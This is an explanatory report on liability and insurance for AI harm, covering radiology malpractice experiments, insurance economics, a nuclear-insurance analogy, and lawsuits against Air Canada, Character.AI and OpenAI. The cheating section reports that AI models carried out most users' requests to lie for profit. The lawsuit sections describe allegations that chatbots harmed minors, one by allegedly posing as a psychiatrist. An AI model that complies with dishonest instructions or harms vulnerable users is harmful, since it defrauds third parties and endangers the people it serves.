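If a radiologist overrules an AI system's flag because she thinks it is a false alarm, and she is wrong, the patient's chance of winning a lawsuit is about 75% instead of 56%. If she follows a false alarm, the hospital may withhold a drug that a stroke patient needs. Bernstein's jurors did not judge that mistake, but the cancer study suggests they would be fairly lenient towards a doctor who followed the AI. The radiologist may therefore follow the system to avoid blame, even when her own judgement is better.

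Jurors' ratings give doctors little reason to protect themselves by ignoring unusual AI advice. In 2020, jurors thought slightly worse of a doctor who overruled a nonstandard recommendation than of one who followed it, and in 2023 they rated the two about equally. Legal scholars had expected doctors to ignore such advice because malpractice law favours standard care.

A hospital can reduce the pressure to follow the AI by having the radiologist read each scan before she sees the AI's answer. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a test with 282 mock jurors. Every juror read that the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had still missed it. When she had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's answer, 74.7% sided with the patient. When she had first read it without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did, according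 to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the second reading protected the radiologist but not the patient. A second reading might catch more bleeding in practice, but the experiment did not test that. The researchers also note in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that reading twice takes time the AI system was supposed to save. AJMC (2026) adds that the benefit of reading twice is unknown when the AI misses the bleeding too.

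The hospital could also avoid the problem by not buying the system, because its radiologists would then have no AI warnings to overrule. Tobia and colleagues caution that their results do not support this choice, because every doctor in their study already had the AI's advice. Based on the radiology verdicts, a hospital whose radiologists missed 100 cases of bleeding without AI would lose roughly 56 lawsuits if every patient sued.

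Now suppose an AI system correctly flags 80 of the 100. If the radiologists ignored every flag, the hospital would lose 70 lawsuits, 60 from the flagged cases and 10 from the rest. If they acted on at least 19 of the flags, it would lose fewer than 56. On these assumptions, fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to refuse an AI system that works, unless the radiologists ignore most of its correct flags. The calculation leaves out false alarms and the price of the system.

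Individual doctors may still want to limit what the system does. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study of 20 people, one family doctor said he would be comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for mistakes. If he were liable himself, he would let the system flag cases but not make decisions. Two others thought AI could help them in a lawsuit by documenting the reasons for a treatment.

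### Telling a machine to cheat

People may take less care if they feel less responsible for what a machine does on their behalf. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested a related prediction about cheating. They showed 597 Americans ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point reported, so anyone could earn more by lying.

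Of the people who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to report through a simple computer program. About 75% were honest when they had to state which number the program should report for each roll, and about 50% when they chose examples for it to learn from. Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar results.

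The 15% figure should be treated with some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and people choosing at random would have picked it 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also compared the totals that people or their programs reported, and their main findings held. The evidence that vague instructions encourage cheating is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

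Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. They also asked participants about their feelings but found no clear pattern, so the evidence for a link to felt responsibility is indirect. Some people may have taken the word "profit" on the dial as permission.

Whether the agent was a machine or a person mattered less when people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. In the die task, 390 people asked AI models to cheat about as often as they asked other people to. In a separate task, participants decided how much income to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended an AI model to declare 82.9% of the income and a human to declare 85.0%.

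The human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A firm that replaces employees with AI agents may therefore lose people who would have refused a harmful order. The AI rates come from older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and may not hold for their successors. Cheating fell most when the user's instructions ended by explicitly forbidding the specific lie, but a deployer would have to foresee each kind of misconduct to do this.

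In the booking example, the travel agency could tell its agent to find the cheapest room without saying how to treat other firms' servers. A law that punishes only harm the agency knew about could reward that vagueness. Strict liability would not, because the agency would owe the guesthouse owner the same amount whatever its instructions said. Köbis and colleagues did not vary liability, so their results cannot show how much difference the liability rule would make.

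### From small stakes to company decisions

The students in Jena earned €8.65 on average, and the die-rollers could earn a bonus of at most 60 cents. People are more likely to be generous when protecting a stranger costs only 17 cents, so the experiment probably overstates how much a developer would spend on safety without liability. It may also understate the effect of liability, because a student could ignore an expected loss of three cents, while a firm that could save $100 million in damages has good reason to calculate its expected losses.

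Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. A manager may earn a bonus for launching on time while the shareholders pay any damages, and the engineer who worries about a test result may have no say in the launch. The students knew the exact chance of an accident and had a calculator on the screen, whereas a developer has to estimate that chance, and its staff may disagree about it.

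Mock jurors read a short account and gave their opinions alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, argue with one another and know that someone will have to pay. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although Tobia and colleagues point out that the verdict lawyers expect influences the settlement. The mock jurors also rated cases in which the patient had already been harmed, while a hospital deciding whether to use AI must consider how often harm will occur.

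None of these experiments changed who would pay for an AI system's mistakes and then measured whether people used the system or how closely they supervised it. The prediction that doctors check less when the developer is liable therefore rests mainly on theoretical models. The closest evidence from real behaviour is Helland and Tabarrok's study of pilots who could no longer sue the makers of their old aircraft.

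## Insurance for AI harm: when it improves safety and what the market offers

Compulsory liability insurance makes a firm with few assets pay in advance for risks it would otherwise ignore, but it also creates moral hazard, because an accident then costs the firm less. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how the insurer sets the premium.

### How the premium affects the decision to test

Under strict liability alone, a developer with $2 billion in assets would skip tests that cost $40 million and would halve its 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. If the law required it to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium, equal to the expected claims, would be $200 million without the tests and $100 million with them. The developer would then run the tests, because spending $40 million would save it $100 million in premiums.

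If the insurer charged $200 million whether or not the developer ran the tests, the developer would skip them. The premium would still discourage launches that are not worth their risk, such as the one that earns $90 million, but it would not reward care. A flat premium would do more damage to safety if the developer had $10 billion of its own, because that developer would run the tests to protect its assets if it were uninsured, and the insurance would remove that reason.

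The insurer can underestimate how much the tests reduce risk and still offer a discount large enough to pay for them. A discount of $40 million is enough, so the insurer has to recognise only 40% of the true reduction. If it believed that the tests cut the chance of an accident only from 2% to 1.7%, it would offer $30 million and the developer would not run them.

Insurers can also set a deductible, an amount the client pays toward each loss before the insurer pays anything. If the premium were the same with or without the tests, the deductible would have to be $4 billion to make them worthwhile, twice what this developer owns. Deductibles can therefore keep a firm careful if it has enough assets to pay them, but otherwise it needs a premium discount or a direct requirement.

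A premium also affects developers that underestimate the risk, because it replaces their own estimate of a future cost with a bill they have to pay now. In the example of a launch with a 20% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, a developer that put the chance at 2% expected to gain $2.6 billion. Full cover at a fair price would cost it $4 billion, more than the $3 billion it would earn, so it would cancel the launch whatever it believed about the risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful developers are probably the ones that underestimate the risk most.

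Insurers can make the same mistake, because the insurer that most underestimates a risk will offer the lowest price and win the client. Trout notes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves against this.

### Inspections, conditions and hidden findings

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a later article by Trout, examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Besides setting prices, an insurer can refuse to cover a firm that lacks certain safeguards, inspect it, advise it, and reject a claim if the firm broke the policy's terms. An insurer can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

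In the booking example, an insurer could require the software firm to limit the agent's requests. The limit costs $10,000 a year and halves an expected $100,000 of harm, so the insurer could afford to discount the premium by up to $50,000. If the firm removed the limit and the agent crashed the guesthouse's server, the insurer could reject the claim. The threat of rejection would keep the firm careful, but if the insurer did reject the claim, the guesthouse owner could collect at most the firm's $50,000. A compulsory scheme could make the insurer pay her first and then let it recover the money from the firm.

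Scholars disagree about how often insurers' efforts to improve safety work. Supporters cite insurers that spread good practice and audited their clients, while critics cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Competition helps explain the failures, because an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and a client can take one insurer's advice and then buy a cheaper policy from another.

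The incentive to hide information is a particular problem for AI. An insurer needs to know about dangerous test results to price the risk, but a lawyer worried about lawsuits might advise the developer not to write them down. After selling the policy, the insurer also benefits from that advice, because it would pay the damages.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurance could help enforce the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports him saying that an insurer could in some circumstances cite a safety issue reported under the agreement to deny executives cover against personal liability. The risk of losing cover might make executives fix problems sooner, but it would also give them a reason to discourage staff from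 reporting any.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers demand a structured technical report before settling a major claim, and that the US government set up an anonymous database for voluntary reports. The technical reports would help insurers learn from accidents that had led to claims. The database might also capture near misses, since firms could report them without giving a victim evidence to use against the firm.

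*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance has the most potential to improve safety when a catastrophe would hurt people other than the firm's customers, because market pressure is weak and managers are prone to misjudge the risk. But insurers also have the fewest past claims to learn from for these accidents.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use performance tests instead of claims records, much as cyber insurers can use the results of simulated attacks on a client's computers. An insurer could give an AI booking agent 10,000 practice tasks and count its mistakes. This would work well for an error that occurs once in a hundred tasks. If the agent did something disastrous once in a million tasks, the same test would have only about a 1% chance of revealing it, even if the agent behaved in the test as it does in real use.

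### When one fault affects thousands of clients

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $25 million in a year, so it needs to keep about that much available.

Now suppose all 1,000 deployers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault that would hit all of them at once. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. It therefore has to keep $1 billion available. If doing so costs 5% a year, each deployer's premium rises from about $11,000 to $60,000.

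A deployer can do little to reduce the extra $49,000 except choose a less common model. The developer could prevent the fault but does not pay the premium.

Insurers already distinguish between these two kinds of loss. In a Financial Times interview cited in AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but that he was much more worried about a failure in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once.

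Trout and colleagues consider losses from upstream model providers' failures uninsurable for now, so they advise insurers to exclude them. This would keep premiums affordable, but it would leave deployers without cover for the faults they are least able to prevent. People harmed by those faults would then depend on what they could recover from the model provider.

### How the American nuclear industry insures itself

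The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers could not cover the worst accident a nuclear reactor might cause. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability and requires reactor owners to arrange layers of cover up to that limit. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
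|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
| Beyond the limit of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides whether to provide more and who pays | No fixed amount |

A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, roughly 0.2% of the sum insured. Owners pay nothing into the second layer until damages from an accident exceed the first. They then pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

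After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims can claim without proving carelessness. The biggest set of claims so far followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Payments and legal costs came to about $71 million, and no accident's claims have yet reached the second layer.

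The second layer gives a reactor's owner only a weak financial reason to prevent a large accident. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the first layer would pay $500 million and the owners of all 95 reactors would split the rest equally, paying $100 million per reactor regardless of which one was at fault. The owner of the reactor at fault would also lose its plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires it to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage and clean-up costs at the site.

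The other owners, however, have good reason to watch it. Owners also insure each other through a mutual, an insurance company owned by its clients. The mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout cites a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then took the warnings to the utility's board and to the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Because the regulator could act on such warnings, the case does not show what an industry body or an insurer could achieve alone.

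Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring its worst possible accidents. Damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The act would limit liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors at one site to $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that the act gives victims a secure source of compensation, which they might otherwise get much later or not at all.

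The two sides compare the act with different alternatives. If owners would otherwise have to insure every possible loss, the limit is a subsidy. If they would otherwise face ordinary liability, the act may increase what victims receive, because a utility with $100 million, as in Shavell's example, could not pay $16 billion by itself.

The act also shows how an exemption for small hazards can leave a large one uncovered. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not have to join the second layer. One planned design puts six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water, for a total of 462 megawatts, yet the whole plant would need a policy of at most $74 million. The federal government would pay for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. An AI law that exempted small developers could create a similar gap if several of them ran copies of the same dangerous model.

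### A nuclear-style scheme for AI developers

Trout wants to apply this system to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable for them and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be limited, and it would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue the deployer.

He accepts that a limit on liability appears to invite carelessness, but points out that a firm's assets already limit what it can pay. A legal limit well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake. Without a limit, he expects premiums to be too expensive. He also doubts that a limit much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only lead them to do less.

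The testing example supports Trout's view on care. With a $5 billion limit and full cover up to that amount, the tests would cut the fair premium from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer would still run them. But outsiders would bear another $50 million of expected harm that the developer did not have to consider when deciding to launch. Trout treats a lower level of activity as a drawback, but in Shavell's model it can be the right response.

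Exclusive liability reduces litigation and lets insurers commit all their money to developers' policies instead of holding some back for deployers. Its drawback is that deployers can become less careful, like the doctor in the model who stops checking the AI system's advice once the developer has to pay. Trout cites research finding that deployers can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous. His argument is therefore stronger when an agent breaks into computers unprompted than when a deployer gives an agent access to a power station.

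Compulsory cover could also solve some of the problems that competition creates for insurers. Insurers would have to pool their money to cover such large risks, so a developer could not switch to a cheaper and less demanding policy. Trout expects such a pool to inspect developers, study how accidents might happen and share its advice, as the nuclear pool does. These predictions are based only on the nuclear industry, where the technology changed far more slowly than AI does.

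*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring insurance only from a few major developers and only for catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that insures nobody else. A captive leaves the loss inside the same group of companies, so no outsider has a reason to check the risk.

If five developers formed a mutual and shared a $10 billion loss equally, each would pay $2 billion. The tests would cost $40 million and save the developer that ran them only $20 million, but they would save the other four a total of $80 million. Those four would therefore want the mutual to require the tests. But because the members would also be competitors, they might use their say in each other's launches to demand more testing than safety required in order to delay a rival.

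The Price-Anderson Act sets the first layer of nuclear liability coverage at the largest amount private insurers will sell (text of the law at OpenJurist). If Congress copied that rule for AI today, the first layer would be small.

### General liability policies that exclude AI

Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. Insurers have begun to exclude AI as well, but no compulsory scheme exists to replace the lost cover.

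Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. If an AI system injured someone, a business and its insurer could dispute whether the business's general liability policy applied. The industry calls this silent cover, and Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry. The price of such a policy is unlikely to depend on how carefully the client uses AI, so silent cover closely resembles the flat premium that gives a developer no reason to test.

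The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) published Verisk's description of the forms, and an article in the National Law Review explains what each one removes from coverage.

| Form | Harm it excludes | Example of a claim it could defeat |
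|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An advertisement written by AI defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | A deck collapses because of an AI system's design error |

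The wording is broad. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, quotes a definition that includes any machine-learning system able to create content or responses, including computer code. A booking agent built on a language model appears to fit this definition, although Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and according to another article in the National Law Review, AI need not be the only cause. A builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim about that project, even if someone had checked the estimate carefully.

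Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 records of these exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the 2,369 as general liability filings, but they also include other types of policy, such as professional liability. The filings show that insurers can use an exclusion in a state, but not how many customers have one in their policies. For example, the large insurer AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately.

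Some insurers have gone further. In several specialist policies, Berkley has introduced what it calls an absolute exclusion, which could apply to almost any use of AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Competition may therefore limit how far the exclusions spread.

An exclusion can improve safety if the policyholder can afford to pay for the harm, because the policyholder then bears the loss. A large hotel chain that loses cover for its chatbot has a new reason to check the chatbot's answers. A software firm with $50,000 has much less reason to change, since it could not pay a $200,000 claim with or without the exclusion. The exclusion also removes the policy that would have paid the victim. Trades Coverage found no state-regulated standalone policy that would restore the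 cover contractors had lost. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when insurers excluded cyber risks from general liability policies.

### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Two specialist start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and the British firm Testudo, have links to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and the company now employs Trout. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said that the largest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

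Some policies have terms that make them less useful than their coverage limits suggest. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose. This lets the insurer assess a new model before the client uses it, but a client might lose its cover without noticing if the developer replaced the model. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the client cannot explain. Even developers cannot fully explain why a language model gives a particular answer, so this exclusion could remove much of the cover a buyer expected.

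Insurers often run simulations to estimate the error rate of a client's system, which amounts to an outside audit. Brokers and insurers told the Wall Street Journal that they could use such checks to impose safeguards on developers and deployers. The article does not name a client that tested more, added a safeguard or delayed a launch because an insurer required it. Older industries provide better evidence. In Michigan, for example, fuel leaks fell after petrol stations had to buy insurance priced by risk.

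The available coverage limits are large enough for insurance to influence small deployers' safety decisions, but large developers are in a different position. A $50 million policy would cover the booking agent's $200,000 accident 250 times over. An insurer that charged a lower premium for a cap on requests could therefore give the software firm a strong reason to install one.

### How the limits compare with a $10 billion harm

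The table shows how much the $40 million tests would reduce the developer's fair premium for policies of different sizes, assuming each policy pays only for this one accident.

| Cover | Amount | Fall in the fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's highest limit for AI errors | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | $300 million | $3 million |
| Loss at one company that Kalinich thought insurers could absorb | $500 million | $5 million |
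| Amount at which the tests break even | $4 billion | $40 million |
| The whole harm | $10 billion | $100 million |

The figure for OpenAI comes from the Financial Times, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Even with perfect pricing, Munich Re's limit would have to be 80 times as large for the discount to pay for the tests. An insurer could instead require the tests as a condition of cover, but a developer would be unlikely to spend $40 million to get a $50 million policy unless it needed one to operate. A law could create that need, as could a large customer that refused to buy from an uninsured developer.

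OpenAI also considered insuring itself with some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. If that money were still available when claims arrived, OpenAI would have far more than $4 billion at stake, and strict liability alone would give it a reason to run the tests. But self-insurance would not bring in an outsider to inspect OpenAI's models or correct its estimate of the risk.

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. The company warned that a catastrophe involving AI could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and potentially for the whole insurance industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The National Law Review quotes a passage in which the company says it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.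 Companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. However, it is consistent with what insurers and brokers say about the coverage limits they can offer.

The lack of insurance cover for a $10 billion harm matters less to Anthropic than to a start-up with a similarly dangerous model. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites reports that investors may value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Its shareholders could lose far more than $4 billion, so they have a strong interest in the tests if courts would hold the company liable. The lack of cover matters more for a catastrophe that even Anthropic could not pay for.

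### Should the government pay for the largest losses?

Some people in the industry want the US government to cover losses above what private insurers will pay. Trout and colleagues expect private coverage limits could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards. They think private policies will not be enough for the largest risks, such as biological weapons or the collapse of critical infrastructure. For these, they suggest a mutual insurer for developers, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

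Government cover could weaken safety if it were free. Suppose the government paid for all harm above $500 million. Without this cover, a developer with $10 billion in assets had enough at stake to run the $40 million tests. With it, the tests would save the developer only $5 million in expected damages, so it would skip them. The developer with $2 billion was already skipping them, so its behaviour wouldn't change.

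The government could charge a premium that fell when a developer reduced its risk, although it would have as much trouble estimating that risk as private insurers do. It could also punish unsafe conduct directly, as the US Department of Energy does with the contractors that run its nuclear sites. The department covers their liability to the public, up to $16.6 billion per accident, but can fine them for breaking safety rules. Employees and directors who knowingly break those rules can face criminal penalties.

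The main argument for government cover is that insurers could withdraw after a disaster and slow the economy. Trout and colleagues note that insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that this withdrawal halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. They warn that if insurers suddenly withdrew after an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage, the slowdown could cost several trillion dollars in lost output.

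Congress would face great pressure to rescue companies and victims in such a crisis, and it would have little time to attach conditions. Developers that expect a rescue already have something close to free government insurance. A law passed beforehand could at least require them to pay for it.

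## What AI companies did after harm and lawsuits

A company that makes its product safer after a lawsuit is usually under other pressure too, and it rarely says which threat it feared most. The order of events helps a little, because a change made before any court has ruled can't be a response to a judgment, though the company may have feared one.

### A discount that Air Canada's chatbot promised

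In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

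The decision placed the loss on Air Canada, which could easily have checked the chatbot's answers against its own policy page. But according to the tribunal, the airline had admitted the error to Moffatt in February 2023, a year before the ruling, and had noted it so that staff could update the chatbot, apparently prompted by his complaint alone.

An award of this size gives an airline little reason to do more, since even a thousand such awards would cost only about C$650,000. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a warning to other deployers that they may have to honour promises made through their chatbots.

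### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI, which two former Google employees founded in 2021, lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. In February 2024, a 14-year-old user in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, Google and Google's parent company that October. She alleged that Character.AI did not tell her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*.

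Character.AI announced new safeguards for minors in the same week, including a message directing users to a suicide-prevention line. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including claims against Google. That November, Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the change.

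Liability probably contributed to these changes, but much of its influence was indirect. CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case* reports that Delaware and other states began investigating after Garcia's lawsuit, and the Los Angeles Times credits the families' lawsuits with prompting new chatbot bills in California. The suits increased the pressure on Character.AI long before it had to pay anyone.

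Character.AI responded faster to Disney. On 18 September 2025, Disney demanded that it remove chatbots based on Disney characters, and by 1 October searches for the best-known ones returned nothing, according to Greenbot's *Disney yanks its characters from Character.AI after child safety scandal*. Disney complained about harm to children and to its own reputation, but its legal claim was about copyright, so it did not have to prove that a conversation had injured anyone. Removing some characters also cost Character.AI less than turning away teenagers.

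Ryan (2026), in *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats*, reports that New York officials recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing with accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. The count does not show how many such interactions there would have been without the new limits. Character.AI disputed the state's description of its safety practices.

### What remained for the families

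In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. States then brought more claims. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character.AI and its two founders as defendants. Pennsylvania sued in May, alleging that a chatbot had posed as a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

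Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each (CNA, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, 2026). It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which Mint attributes to the cost of computing power and AI specialists. The company also blamed its legal expenses. Lawsuits may have hastened the bankruptcy, but the company would have been in trouble without them because it was losing about $100 million a year.

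The families' settlements in five private cases were still neither final nor paid, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German summary of Reuters reporting. If Character.AI cannot pay its share, those families become creditors of a bankrupt firm. They would usually be paid after lenders with a claim on particular assets and after the costs of the bankruptcy.

Other people had already received, or were about to receive, much more money from deals involving the company's technology and staff.

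| Deal | Value | Could creditors claim it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's licensing deal, 2024 | $2.7 billion | Only what was left in the company |
| Disney's pay for former Character.AI staff, over three years | $180 million | No |
| Sale of the app and business | $24.7 million in cash | Yes, if the judge approves the sale |
| Disney's technology licence | $20 million | Yes, if the judge approves the deal |

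Google hired Character.AI's founders as part of its 2024 deal. Disney later hired 66 of the remaining 86 employees, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, and expected to pay them nine times as much as it offered for the licence. An AI company's staff can take their knowledge to another employer before creditors can collect, whereas a Texas driller cannot move its wells. An AI firm can therefore quickly become judgment-proof, even if investors recently valued it at $1 billion, as they did Character.AI in 2023.

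The two bankruptcy sales would bring in $44.7 million, or 45% to 89% of the company's estimated liabilities, before subtracting lawyers' fees and further operating losses. Two more months of losses at the earlier rate would use up at least $16 million.

### Selling the app without the old claims

The app's buyer is Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave. According to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, the parties announced the deal on 2 December 2026, but it still needed a judge's approval. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked the court the next day to delay the sale hearing by a week.

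In October, forty attorneys general asked the judge to protect young users and their data. Their lawyer said the states would work with a buyer on safeguards to keep the same harms from recurring under a new owner (CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*). The first proposed sale included about 2.1 million minors' accounts, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). Under the December terms, Smirks and Pangs would not receive those accounts or their data.

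Leaving the children's accounts out of the sale protects their records, but does not determine whether the new owner may admit minors later. Chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut could do more to protect children, because they would apply to whoever ran the service. The laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026).

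The states also objected to what the sale might do to existing claims. A buyer in an American bankruptcy usually acquires the seller's assets without its debts. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, called the sale a "guise to eviscerate legal liability". Making the buyer take on the claims might not get existing victims more money, because bidders would offer less. The stronger objection is that owners have less reason to make a product safe if they expect to leave its debts behind.

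Disney had negotiated releases from liability for itself and the former employees. Realtid reports that the judge let the sale process continue without approving those releases, which the court could consider later. The licence gives Disney the technology without the chatbot service that caused the disputes. Disney may have preferred this for business reasons, but it also makes Disney less likely to be liable for the old service.

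### Google as a co-defendant

Google matters to the families because it could pay any likely award in full, and Character.AI's bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against other defendants. A Texas mother alleged in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Google had knowingly helped develop Character.AI. Google denied any role in designing or managing the product. The parties settled in principle without a verdict on this dispute, and the amount Google agreed to contribute is not publicly known.

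A large company that may have to pay for a start-up partner's accidents has a reason to choose carefully, as does a manufacturer that must pay whatever an insolvent user cannot. Google made its licensing deal two months before Garcia sued, so her lawsuit cannot have influenced it. The lawsuit may lead large companies to demand safer products in later deals, or to keep a greater distance from small developers.

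### ChatGPT and teenage users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. OpenAI described planned safeguards the same day and introduced parental controls at the end of September. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can restrict some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also announced that it would estimate users' ages and treat likely minors differently.

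OpenAI made these changes before any court had ruled on the Raines' claims. The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but OpenAI also faced other pressure. The week the suit was filed, 44 attorneys general told OpenAI and 11 other companies that they would hold them accountable for harm to children, according to TechSpot's *44 attorneys general warn AI firms*. In September, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry that included OpenAI and Character.AI. Five weeks is also a short time to build such controls, so OpenAI may have started on them before the suit.

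In a later lawsuit, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that ChatGPT alerted nobody after he asked about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026 (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). No court has decided whether OpenAI was at fault. But alerts that depend on linked accounts cannot reach parents who have not linked theirs, and parents who see no danger have little reason to link them.

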